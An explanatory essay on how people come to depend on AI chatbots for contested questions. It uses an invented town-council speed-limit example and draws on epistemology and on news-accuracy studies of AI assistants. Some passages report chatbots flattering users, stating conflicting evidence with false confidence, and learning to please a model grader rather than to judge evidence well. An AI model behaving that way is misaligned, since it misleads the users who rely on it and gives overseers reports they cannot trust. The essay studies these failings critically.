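# Epistemic Dependence on AI Systems and the Human Capacity to Judge Contested Questions

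## What epistemic dependence is, and which questions are contested

Epistemic dependence is reliance on another person or a system for beliefs that one cannot or does not check. People have long depended on doctors, teachers, newspapers and neighbours for such beliefs. Now they also depend on chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to generate new text. People ask these chatbots to sift evidence, check claims and sometimes say who is right in a dispute. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have each studied parts of this dependence, often using different names for related ideas.

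### A public meeting

An invented example makes the terms easier to distinguish. Two years ago, a town cut the speed limit on its residential streets from 30 to 20 miles an hour, and the council is about to vote on whether to keep the lower limit. The evening before the public meeting, a resident asks a chatbot whether the limit worked. It replies in four fluent paragraphs that it did, that collisions with injuries fell by a fifth, and that studies from other towns show similar results. She does not open the links, but she repeats the summary at the meeting, including the figure. Nobody there has a better number. The clerk records hers in the minutes, and two councillors mention it when they vote to keep the limit.

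She may well be right. Without the chatbot she might have brought only an impression of the traffic outside her own window, so the summary could have left her better informed. Still, she deferred to the chatbot. She adopted the answer because the chatbot gave it and did not weigh the evidence herself. In the hall the answer then gained some epistemic authority, the standing of a source that people treat as settling what to believe. It also came close to adjudication, which means deciding between rival claims in a way that others treat as the answer.

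### Hardwig's account of dependence

The philosopher Hardwig (1985) begins *Epistemic Dependence* with a list of things he believes without having the evidence for them, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine collecting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

Hardwig considers two people, A and B, and a proposition *p*. A has inquired into the matter and has evidence for *p*. B has not, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig argues that this makes B's belief in *p* rational, even if B could not carry out A's inquiry or judge its quality, and might not understand it. The resident's dependence is milder than B's, because she could probably have read a table of collisions herself.

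Hardwig considers B's reasons odd because they are not evidence for *p*. On his view, the case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence, and a chain of people citing one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. One could object that an expert's word seems to be evidence in the ordinary sense, because it gives B a reason to think *p* more likely. Hardwig anticipates this objection and replies that most of his argument needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend logically on A's.

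Experts depend on others too. Hardwig's example is a particle physics article with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how the team arrived at a given number in the article. Dependence is therefore not in itself a fault. Hardwig calls thinking for oneself about everything a "romantic ideal", and anyone who tried it would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

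Hardwig's A is a person, though, and a chatbot fits that role awkwardly. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) borrows the philosopher Miranda Fricker's distinction between informants, who are agents conveying information, such as witnesses, and mere sources, which are states of affairs an inquirer can learn from, such as footprints. The essay claims that in ordinary conversation people treat chatbots as informants by default, arguing with them and getting annoyed when an answer is evasive. Its support for this is partly introspective, and it allows that researchers and developers may still treat chatbots as mere sources. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) makes the compatible point that open-ended claims in confident prose resemble testimony, so even a wrong answer can invite deference.

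Users can more easily judge how far to trust simpler machines. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long its cycle will take. Its owner treats the estimate as a kind of testimony, compares it with the actual finishing time and adjusts. The resident will get no such correction about the speed limit, because there is no clear signal when a policy hasn't worked.

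Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that these models can reliably pass on information whose grounds people established earlier, but do not themselves hold reflective justification for it. If that is correct, the chatbot is a link in Hardwig's chain, and the chain ends (if it ends properly at all) with whoever counted the collisions.

Hardwig also limits his argument in two ways. He confines it to propositions for which there is evidence, and he grants that when the best experts disagree, a layperson has no method for choosing between them. She must then suspend belief or form a belief on a basis that is admittedly not rational. Many of the questions that people argue about in public lack such evidence or divide the best experts.

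### Three questions inside "did it work?"

A contested question is one on which informed people disagree because the evidence is mixed, the terms are open to interpretation, or values are involved. People also use the term loosely for public disputes over facts that someone could look up. The resident's question includes a dispute over checkable facts, a question on which the evidence is mixed, and a question of value and meaning.

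**The checkable dispute** is whether the police recorded fewer injury collisions on these streets in the year after the change than in the year before. One councillor says the number went up, another says it went down, and the police log shows which is right. If it shows 30 before and 24 after, the chatbot's "a fifth" is correct. The log may miss collisions that nobody reported, so it can settle only the claim about recorded collisions.

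**The question of mixed evidence** is whether the limit caused the fall. If collisions happen independently and at a steady rate, the difference between two yearly counts this small has a standard deviation of about seven (the square root of 30 + 24), so a fall of six could easily be chance. If the council chose these streets after an unusually bad year, some fall was likely even without the limit. Roadworks may have sent traffic elsewhere, and studies from other towns may disagree. The question has a correct answer, but informed people can look at all the available evidence and still disagree about it.

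**The question of value and meaning** is what "worked" should mean. A parent may care about injuries, a delivery driver about journey times, and someone else about noise or the cost of enforcement. They could accept every number in the police log, agree on what caused the fall, and still disagree on this question.

*Essentially Contested Concepts*, by the philosopher Gallie (1956), is the classic treatment of disputes about meaning. People who argue over whether a picture is a work of art may disagree about how to use the words, unlike people who argue over whether it is painted in oils or in tempera. Gallie imagines a championship with no points or official judges, in which every team has its own style of play and the title belongs to whoever plays the game best. Each team's supporters keep claiming the title and trying to convert the others. Gallie argues that some real disputes are like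 this, in that no argument resolves them but respectable arguments and evidence sustain them.

Gallie sets conditions for calling a concept essentially contested. People must use the concept to appraise an achievement. The achievement must have several parts that people can rank differently, and it must stay open to change as circumstances change. Each side must also recognise that others contest its use of the word. Gallie argues that the sides are contesting the same thing, rather than using one word for different things, if their rival uses all descend from an exemplar whose authority they all accept.

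"Worked" probably fails that last test. There is no exemplary speed limit that everyone in the hall looks back to, and the council could drop the word and list injuries, journey times and costs separately. That would resolve the verbal part of the dispute, but not the question of how many minutes of driving an avoided injury is worth. If someone called the meeting itself "democratic", that word would be much closer to what Gallie had in mind.

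Only the checkable dispute gives a clear score for accuracy. Accuracy is the share of answers that match a key, and the key must be based on something that both sides accept and that does not depend on the answers being tested, such as the police log. For the causal question, a grader could use the majority view of experts as a stand-in, but when experts are split, agreement with the majority is not the same as accuracy.

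*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) considers automated decisions such as loans, and distinguishes a decision that matches the hidden fact (this applicant would have repaid) from one that the evidence warrants. In the paper's notation, *p*(*x*) is the probability of the hidden fact given the observed features *x*, and the warranted decision is "yes" when *p*(*x*) exceeds a threshold τ. A decision can meet one standard and fail the other. If the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that the limit reduced collisions, the unqualified claim that "it worked" may turn out true and still overstate what the evidence supported. The paper also stresses that the threshold is itself an ethical choice, so the council faces another value question when it asks how sure it ought to be before it acts.

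There is no answer key for what an avoided injury is worth, so a grader can mark a summary down for getting a number wrong or leaving out the delivery driver's side, but not for its verdict.

This limits what experiments can show. Researchers call a person's reliance on a system appropriate when the person accepts its correct advice and rejects its incorrect advice, so they can measure it only on questions with known answers. Those results may carry over to the other questions the town is arguing about, but that inference needs its own support.

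### What can go wrong at each step

Automation bias is following an automated recommendation against contrary evidence, or without looking for any. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on hiring software, quotes a standard definition that divides the resulting errors into two kinds. A commission error is acting on a wrong recommendation. The resident would commit one if she repeated "a fifth" when the council's own report, on her kitchen table, correctly gave the fall as a tenth. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. The police changed how they record collisions halfway through the period, but the summary left this out, so she never considered it.

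Automation complacency is checking a system too little because it usually works. The resident has asked the same chatbot about bin collections and planning notices for months, and it has been right, so she has stopped opening the links. Automation bias instead describes what she does with the chatbot's recommendation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the research, treats the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena in which attention is central.

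Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Cognitive Offloading* (2016) gives the examples of tilting one's head to look at a rotated image and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The resident offloads when she has the chatbot condense a forty-page report instead of reading it herself. This is not wrong in itself. She goes further, to belief offloading, when she lets the system form her view of whether the limit worked, and perhaps later keep or revise that view for her.

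Deskilling is the loss, through lack of practice, of an ability a person once had. In an older, related sense, it means that a task comes to require less skill. *Deskilling dilemma* (El Tarhouny and Farghaly, 2026), an opinion article on medical education, uses the word both for this older sense and for the erosion of a person's independent reasoning. The first can happen without the second. One evening with a chatbot would not deskill the resident, but she would be deskilled if she used to read council reports closely enough to spot a missing comparison and, after some years of reading summaries instead, no longer could.

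*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes never-skilling from mis-skilling. Never-skilling is failing to develop an ability because the AI does the work that would have built it, which might describe a new councillor who has never read an evaluation without help. Mis-skilling is learning something distorted from faulty output. For example, a resident might practise judging policies but learn from bad summaries that any fall after a policy proves the policy worked.

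Contestability is the practical possibility of challenging a decision, having it properly reviewed and getting it reversed. It is a feature of the council's procedure more than of anyone's state of mind. Under the test in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), an affected person must be able to see how to challenge the decision, get a prompt and impartial reconsideration, and receive an explanation and a remedy that make sense in publicly declared terms. A shopkeeper at the meeting who doubts the figure would need to find out where it came from, and the council would need a way to reopen a vote that relied on it.

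Authors differ on how broadly to define contestability. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) extends it to human operators and third parties as well as the person the decision concerns. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define it more narrowly, as giving that person enough information to demand that the decision be revoked. Like Freiesleben and colleagues, they distinguish it from recourse, which tells people how to get a better result next time. Telling a driver who gets an automated speeding fine to slow down gives her recourse, but if the camera misread her number plate, she needs to contest the fine.

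### Three separate losses

People who worry about dependence on AI often conflate three harms: holding a wrong belief now, becoming less able to judge later, and losing a say in who decides. Any of these can occur without the others.

If the true fall was a tenth and the resident believes it was a fifth, her belief is wrong, but she may be as able as ever to read the police log. If somebody shows it to her, she can correct her belief in a minute.

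A person's ability to judge can weaken even if every answer she gets from an AI is correct. Hila worries that reliable output gives people less reason to understand the grounds for their beliefs, and so leaves them less able to carry out their duties as professionals and citizens. Hila argues for this effect but does not measure it. Measuring it requires testing unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task after the AI is removed, because scores achieved with the AI cannot reveal the loss and may well hide it.

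The loss of say is about standing and procedure, and it can happen even when the figure is right and the resident's skills are intact. The shopkeeper still wants to dispute the figure but has nobody to dispute it with. The resident does not know how the chatbot arrived at it, the councillors took it from her, and the company that runs the chatbot has no duty to the town. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) describes the general pattern as a shift of epistemic labour from people to systems without a matching transfer of accountability. Hardwig had already warned that dependence on human experts at this scale threatens autonomy, responsibility, equality and democracy, though he left the matter for another occasion. More accurate chatbots would not by themselves fix this problem and might make it worse, since a council that has rarely seen the summaries fail has less reason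 to keep a way of challenging them.

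## When it is reasonable to defer to a machine

The resident who repeated the chatbot's figure at the meeting may have acted sensibly. If a source is right more often than she is, adopting its answers will give her fewer false beliefs than working everything out herself. Mixing in her own judgement can make her less accurate than deferring entirely.

Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions about local policy correctly 90 per cent of the time, a user does so 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 34 per cent of the questions, and the chatbot will be right in about four out of five of those disagreements. If the user always defers, she will be right 90 per cent of the time. If she trusts her own answer in a random half of the disagreements, she will be right 80 per cent of the time. Trusting her own answer improves her accuracy only if she can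 pick out disagreements in which she is right more than half of the time, and she may feel sure without being able to do that.

### Preemption and its critics

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski bases her theory of authority over belief on this kind of reasoning. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority*, an authority is whatever a conscientious person would let "stand in for" them in seeking the truth. It can be a person, an object or even a strategy, so a chatbot could count as one.

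Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, quotes Zagzebski's two grounds for taking a source as an authority. A person should do so when she conscientiously judges that believing the source is more likely than working the question out herself to give her the truth, or to give her a belief that will survive her own reflection. Zagzebski (2017), in *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, calls survival under reflection the only test anyone has that a belief fits its object. The test is weaker for someone who also reflects with the chatbot she is deferring to, since it can repeat the same mistake each time she asks.

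On Zagzebski's preemption view, which is her most disputed claim, the fact that the authority believes something replaces the person's other reasons rather than adding to them. She may still remember those reasons, but she no longer bases her belief on them. Jäger traces the supporting argument to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who thinks that someone who always endorses the authority's judgement lowers her error rate to the authority's, and that only full preemption will achieve this.

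The main objection to preemption is that she should combine the chatbot's answer with her own reasons. In the example above, when she and the chatbot agree, they are right about 95 per cent of the time, and when they disagree, the chatbot is right about 79 per cent of the time. If she combines the reasons correctly, she still gives the chatbot's answer every time and is still right 90 per cent of the time, but she also knows which answers to be surer of. Preemption would leave her 90 per cent sure of all of them. So preemption is better only if she would otherwise give her own judgement too much weight. That is a real danger, but it comes from how people reason and doesn't show that authority itself requires preemption.

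Adding also lets her use information that the authority lacks. Jäger tells a story from the philosopher Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot calculated that he should fly a certain route at 9,500 feet. His instructor told him that 5,500 feet was enough, named a different route, gave no reasons and took off. Bocheński eventually followed, but nothing suggests that the instructor had considered his calculations. The resident may know that roadworks closed her street for two months in the year after the change. If the chatbot's sources leave out the closure, she would be wrong to disregard it.

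Defenders of preemption answer that a good authority has usually considered the layperson's reasons already, so adding them would count them twice. This is a fair worry about the council report, if the chatbot has summarised it, but not about the closed street. Jäger adds that even when an expert relies on the same reason as the layperson, learning this gives the layperson new support for thinking the reason is good.

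Some defenders of deference make an exception for things a layperson can check as well as an expert can. In their example, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye, but a layperson looks up on a clear evening and can't see it. They say the question is then outside the astronomer's authority. Jäger finds this odd, because by the same logic the astronomer would lose her authority even if the layperson did see the comet.

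Jäger also describes a moderate position, which limits preemption to cases where the person is clueless and knows that the source is highly reliable. That seems right for many of the questions people ask chatbots, but it can be hard to know that a source is reliable. Someone who grew up among extremists may conscientiously judge that their leaders are her best route to the truth. Jäger replies that such leaders are not authorities, since they are not actually better placed to know, but concedes that this does not help people choose the right authorities. The debate continues in *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025), which examines what people owe to those who know more than they do if the preemption thesis fails.

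### Goldman's five tests

Hardwig described a layperson's reliance on experts as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks this is too pessimistic. A layperson who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim may still have reasons to think that one expert's grounds are better than another's. Goldman considers five sources of such reasons: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests and track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to this line of work, agrees that trying to settle the issue oneself instead is extremely unpromising. Goldman was writing about human experts, and some of his tests work better than others on a chatbot.

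When two experts argue, a layperson usually can't check their premises or say how strongly these support the conclusion. But she can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to. Goldman takes this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. He puts much less weight on quick and smooth delivery, which skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses also have. Chatbots write fluently whatever the quality of their evidence. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) notes that language models can produce logical, authoritative-sounding text even when they are making things up. A resident who asks a chatbot for the case for a speed limit could also ask for the case against it. If both were equally fluent, she would know that fluency was little help in judging between them.

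*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* predicts that AI systems will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and finds it plausible that they will not be reliably truthful. It argues that if both happened, persuasive machine-made arguments would undercut beliefs people had formed through argument, giving them reason to distrust their grounds for those beliefs without showing that the beliefs were false. Even a sound argument would lose some of its value, because an unsound one would have convinced the same person. The conclusion depends on the forecast, but the same problem arises whenever a listener can't tell sound arguments from unsound ones.

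Agreement among experts looks like a stronger test, and Goldman uses probability theory to show when it is. Let H be a claim, and let X(H) and Y(H) mean that experts X and Y believe it. Learning that X believes H should multiply the odds on H by

P(X(H) | H) / P(X(H) | not-H).

Learning that Y believes it too should multiply them again by

P(Y(H) | X(H) and H) / P(Y(H) | X(H) and not-H).

If Y is a disciple who copies X on everything, the numerator and denominator of the second fraction both equal one, so Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same is true if Y follows X only 80 per cent of the time, as long as Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

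Suppose the resident starts with even odds and asks a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time. Its answer moves the odds to 9 to 1. Agreement from a second chatbot that was equally accurate and fully independent would move them to 81 to 1. But if the second agrees with the first in 95 per cent of the cases where the first is right and 60 per cent of those where it is wrong, its agreement moves the odds to only about 14 to 1. Models trained on similar text may well share mistakes like this. Goldman allows a second person's agreement to count if that person reached the view by a separate route, or examined the first person's reasons and could have rejected them. A second system that consulted the police log would therefore help the resident more than one that had read the first system's summary.

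Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered what those experts consider basic. He also cites Robyn Dawes, whose critique of the mental health profession cast doubt on its expertise despite its many credentials. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to a credential is a benchmark score, such as one on a standard set of medical or legal questions. Marchal and colleagues object that most tests of factual accuracy are narrow question-and-answer sets with fixed sources, and they want agreed standards of competence in each field before widespread use. A pass may also mean less for a machine, because a doctor who passed her exams has usually also spent years with patients and learned to notice when a story doesn't make sense, and we can't infer that experience or skill from a program's exam answers.

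The test of interests is often the easiest for a layperson to apply. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. (Companies may also choose to study their most promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap.) The company behind the resident's chatbot probably has no stake in her town's speed limit, but it does have a stake in whether she comes back, and agreeing with her may please her more than correcting her. Marchal and colleagues list flattery among the risks and accept that encouraging critical thought can conflict with satisfying the user. They all work at Google, which builds such systems, so a reader might apply the same test to their paper. Comparing providers won't expose an incentive they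 all share, much as Goldman warns that laypeople struggle to detect a bias shared by a whole discipline.

Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a layperson can get about an expert. To score the expert, she needs to know the right answers, and Goldman points out that a question she can't answer now may be one she can answer later. In 2000 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right in advance must have knowledge or methods that others lack, especially if each question has so many possible answers that guessing would be hopeless. The same goes for a mechanic whose repairs keep working.

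This test suits machines well, because anyone can put thousands of questions to an AI system and score the answers. Forecasting tournaments use questions about future events, so the answers cannot already be in the system's training text. A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (one if the event occurred, zero if not), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it does not, and someone who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. A system that matched the best human forecasters over several hundred such questions would have the kind of record Goldman asks for, and a layperson would have good grounds for preferring its forecasts to her own.

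### From checkable answers to contested ones

A good forecasting record is weaker evidence of reliability on contested questions. Forecasting tournaments use questions that someone will be able to settle, so they leave out much of what people argue about. Next year's count will settle whether the police record fewer than 25 injury collisions on the town's streets, but waiting won't settle what caused the earlier fall or what an avoided injury is worth.

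Some of the skill may carry over to the causal question, since forecasting collisions and explaining them both require a sense of how much yearly counts vary by chance, but someone would have to show that it does. One could ask a system to judge policies from weak early studies and compare its verdicts with later randomised trials, though only for policies that get such trials. Training may also differ between the two kinds of question. Marchal and colleagues describe how developers now train models on tasks that lack automatic answer checks by having another model grade the output against a list of criteria. A system that does well in such training has learned to produce output that the grader scores highly, which may or may not be the same as judging the evidence well. A track record also applies to only one version of a system, which the company may soon replace.

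A machine-checked proof requires far less trust. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows by fixed rules. If the proof passes, it doesn't matter whether a professor or an AI system wrote it, or whether the author was careless or had something to gain. Readers still have to trust the kernel and the axioms, and check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For example, the kernel would accept a proof that every even prime greater than two is a perfect square, which is true but uninformative because there are no such primes.

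Nothing like the kernel can check the claim that the speed limit worked. The resident can check parts of the chatbot's answer, such as whether the links lead to real studies, whether those studies contain the figures, and whether 24 is a fifth less than 30. She can't check in the same way how much weight to give a study from another town against a local count that could easily be due to chance. So she can reasonably defer more on some sentences of the answer than on others, even though the chatbot states them all in the same confident tone.

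### Being right and having reasons

Suppose two residents believe that recorded collisions fell by a fifth. One calculated this from the police log, and the other asked a chatbot that is never wrong about such things. Many philosophers, called reliabilists, hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, and by that standard both residents are justified. Others, called internalists, think that a justified believer must have access to the reasons that support the belief. On a stricter version of this view, only the resident who read the log is justified.

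Hila tries to combine the two standards, arguing that people should understand the basis of a claim or, failing that, consistently evaluate the reliability of its source, and that they have a duty to do so within their own areas of competence. On this account, the resident could rely on a chatbot if she had looked into its reliability, but the council's traffic engineer would have to do more.

If the police announce that they changed how they record collisions halfway through the year, the resident who read the log can work out how this affects her belief, while the other has to ask again. Jäger makes a related point against preemption. Understanding a subject involves appreciating how much each reason counts for or against a claim, and good teachers usually want pupils to see which of their own reasons were good and where the others went wrong, rather than swap them all for the teacher's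 opinion. A chatbot can do some of this teaching if a person asks it to. A reliabilist can fairly reply that nobody has time to understand everything, and that the resident may not care to understand collision statistics, but this reply is less persuasive for someone who is about to vote on the issue.

Others doubt that relying on a tool does people any harm. On the extended mind view, a person's thinking can take place partly outside the head. The usual example is a man with a failing memory who keeps addresses in a notebook and consults it as readily as other people consult their memories, so the notebook serves as part of his memory. *Position* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes how people have always handed memory, calculation and coordination to tools such as writing, which often reorganised mental work and made it more specialised rather than causing it to decline.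 On this view, asking whether the resident can judge a policy without a chatbot is a bit like asking whether an accountant can keep the books without paper.

Gutoreva and colleagues accept much of this, and even argue that designers should model AI as part of the self. But they think generative AI differs from earlier tools because it explains, combines evidence, compares alternatives and recommends one. The man with the notebook decided what was worth writing down, and someone using a calculator still judges whether the total looks plausible. If a chatbot also judges what is plausible, its user may have nothing of her own to compare the answer with. They think the danger is unstructured delegation rather than the loss of any particular skill. They also stress source monitoring, which means keeping track of whether one saw, inferred or was told something. A resident who has come to think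 of the chatbot's view as her own is unlikely to apply any of Goldman's tests to it. Theirs is a position paper, though, and finding out how often people hand over the evaluation requires measurement.

### Three conditions for trusting an AI system

Marchal and colleagues ask what would make a machine worth trusting. They lean towards reliabilism, the view that a system need not understand anything as long as its outputs are reliably true. Their three conditions for trust are demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour.

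Besides scoring well on factual questions, a competent system should distinguish established facts, inferences, opinions and speculation, which the paper claims current models frequently mix up. It should explain why a debate exists, for instance because data are missing or people interpret them differently, and recognise a firm scientific consensus even when a vocal fringe disputes it. It should also keep its information consistent over time, so that when it learns of a new pope, it updates related claims about the Catholic church. A competent answer to the resident would give both collision counts, warn that a fall of six could be chance, and point out that whether the limit "worked" also depends on what she values.

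The paper uses "falsifiability" to mean that a system should present its claims in a form that lets other people prove them wrong. When asked, the system should set out its evidence, how it vetted that evidence, how much weight it gave to conflicting items, and what would overturn its conclusion. This account would make up for much of what fluent argument conceals, if it is true. Marchal and colleagues warn that a model's written step-by-step reasoning can be a plausible story for an answer that was already fixed. Such a story can still be useful where the resident can check its premises, because the police log contains the same numbers whatever led the chatbot to cite it. But she can't check how much weight the chatbot actually gave each item, so she has to take the stated weights on trust.

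The paper's list of virtues includes truthfulness, honesty about the limits of one's knowledge and a readiness to revise beliefs. The paper judges these by behaviour alone and leaves aside whether a machine has inner states. It reports that models tend to be overconfident and generally fail to correct their own errors without outside feedback, but the studies it cites for those two failings date from 2020 to 2023 and so describe much older systems than the ones people use now.

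The framework does not specify how much error is too much. Under its proposal, the public should help set that threshold for fields such as medicine and law. It also recognizes a conflict between openness and ease of use. Users may ignore a long explanation, or trust the system more simply because it gave one. A full audit trail would therefore be most useful to the town if someone with time and some training, such as the clerk or a local reporter, followed it before the vote.

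## How an AI system turns mixed evidence into one answer

The resident typed one question and got four paragraphs back. To produce an answer like this, a chatbot connected to a search engine usually interprets the question, writes search queries, retrieves pages, picks passages from them, weighs the passages that conflict, and writes a summary, which may sound confident or tentative. Each step leaves out information, and the resident can see only some of what is missing. Companies build these systems differently and keep many details private, but the general pattern is similar.

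### From the question to the sources

The resident asked whether the limit "worked". The system took this to mean fewer injury collisions, so it left journey times, noise and the cost of enforcement out of its search. She could have noticed that the answer omitted them, but nothing in it showed that the system had chosen how to interpret her question.

A question can also introduce a mistake into the search. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested six chatbots on same-day BBC stories. Models that answered 88 to 96 per cent of ordinary questions correctly got only 19 to 70 per cent right when the researchers added a subtle false detail. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64 per cent of the time. If the resident had asked why collisions fell by half, the system might have explained the fall even though it never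 happened.

The answer also depends on how the search queries are worded, because "20 mph limit fewer collisions" and "20 mph limit no effect" will bring up different pages. Some products show users the queries, but they don't show the pages that other queries would have found. When Suzgun and colleagues asked questions in Hindi, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The chatbots' accuracy on these questions was 79 per cent, compared with 89 to 91 per cent for the other regions.

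A search can return only pages that are in its index and that publishers let it use. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, asked four AI tools about current affairs. According to City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources*, ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews used it in 52.5 per cent of responses. The Guardian, which has licensing agreements with some AI firms, appeared in 58 per cent of ChatGPT's answers. A reader of those answers would see the links to the Guardian but no sign that the BBC was missing.

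The system then typically cuts the pages into passages, ranks them by how closely they match the query, and gives the top few to the language model. A sentence saying that injury collisions fell by a fifth matches the resident's question well, but an appendix explaining that the police changed how they record collisions may share none of her words, so it can easily be left out. She could find the appendix by opening the council's report, but the answer usually won't show which passages the model received.

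### Twelve studies and two answers

Suppose the search finds all twelve studies of 20 mph limits in other towns (the numbers here are invented). Seven found that injury collisions fell, and five found no clear change. Five of the seven positive studies only compared the same streets before and after the change. The remaining seven of the twelve also followed similar streets that kept the old limit, which helps separate the effect of the limit from national trends and chance.

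| Design | Number of studies | Change in each study | Standard error of each | Found an effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after only | 5 | −20% | 8 points | Yes |
| With comparison streets | 2 | −12% | 5 points | Yes |
| With comparison streets | 5 | +1% | 5 points | No |

The standard error is roughly how far chance alone would typically move a result. Here, a study "found an effect" if its result is more than about two standard errors from zero. Analysts commonly combine studies by weighting each one by 1 divided by the square of its standard error. A study with comparison streets therefore gets a weight of 1/25, or 0.04, and a before-and-after study gets 1/64, or about 0.016.

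One defensible rule is to include all the evidence. The weighted average is then a 6.5 per cent fall in injury collisions, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.2 to 9.8 per cent. The one-line answer is "Yes, 20 mph limits reduce injury collisions."

Another defensible rule is to include only studies with comparison streets. In those studies, injury collisions fell by an average of 2.7 per cent, with an interval from a 6.4 per cent fall to a 1.0 per cent rise. Since that interval includes zero, the one-line answer is "No, the better studies don't show that 20 mph limits reduce injury collisions."

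There is a case for each rule. Councils often change the limit after a bad year, so before-and-after studies tend to exaggerate the benefit. But drivers who get used to 20 may also slow down on comparison streets, which would hide a real effect. A random-effects analysis, which allows the true effect to differ between towns, changes the figures but leaves both answers the same.

The two results also differ less than the answers do. Both intervals include a fall of 5 per cent, and the answers become opposites only when someone reduces each interval to a yes or a no.

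Researchers writing a systematic review normally state their rules for including studies in advance, so that readers can object to them. A chatbot may not state a rule or apply one consistently, and it may not have read all twelve studies. If it read three at random, all three would agree in 45 of the 220 possible sets (about one in five), and it would have no conflict to report. In 80 of the sets, at least two of the three studies would show no effect. Search rankings aren't random, but they don't give the resident a better view of how the studies were selected.

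The system could avoid choosing between the rules by writing two sentences: "Simple before-and-after studies find falls of about a fifth. Most studies with comparison streets find no clear change."

### Conflict and confidence in the final text

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) measured how often answers leave out such disagreement. In their opening example, from September 2025, the AI search tool Perplexity was asked "Should we all get vaccinated?" It retrieved several reliable documents with differing views, but strongly recommended vaccination for everyone and left out exceptions such as severe allergies.

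Their method splits an answer into single claims and compares each claim with each retrieved document. A claim counts as conflicting if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. A second score is the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim, averaged over all claims. In the speed limit example, "20 mph limits reduce injury collisions" would score 5/12, or about 0.42. A sentence reporting both kinds of result should score zero, because the method counts a document as supporting a claim even if the document supports only part of the claim. Older measures would pass both sentences, since they check only whether some document supports the claim.

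Liu and colleagues gave three models 100 contested questions, along with web pages known to disagree. On average, 51 to 54 per cent of the claims in an answer were conflicting. Two prompts asking for balance barely helped. The best result with any prompt was 50 per cent, and the more insistent of the two made one model's result slightly worse.

The models were GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B, which are smaller than the leading systems. The score also counts documents regardless of quality. One unreliable web page is enough to make a well-established claim "conflicting", and a weak speed limit study counts as much as a strong one. So an answer with a good score acknowledges disagreement but may still weigh it badly.

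The last step is setting the tone. A model can produce "studies clearly show" as easily as "studies disagree", and the resident sees only the words. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested four AI assistants on 3,113 news questions. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that they refused to answer only 17, or 0.5 per cent, down from 3 per cent in an earlier BBC test. One BBC evaluator complained that the assistants filled gaps with explanation, whereas a good journalist would explain the limits of what is known.

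The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) includes a case in which Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not made one. The main report, which the toolkit accompanies, cites OpenAI research suggesting that one cause of overconfidence is that training and tests reward guessing, since a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" earns nothing.

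### Measured accuracy and sourcing

In the main part of the EBU and BBC study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Perplexity and Gemini in May and June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant added value judgements missing from its source. They could record no issue, some issues or significant issues. The toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

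They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem (31 per cent), followed by accuracy (20 per cent) and missing context (14 per cent). Gemini raised the overall figure a great deal, with significant issues in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 per cent for the other three. All four had accuracy problems in 18 to 22 per cent of their answers.

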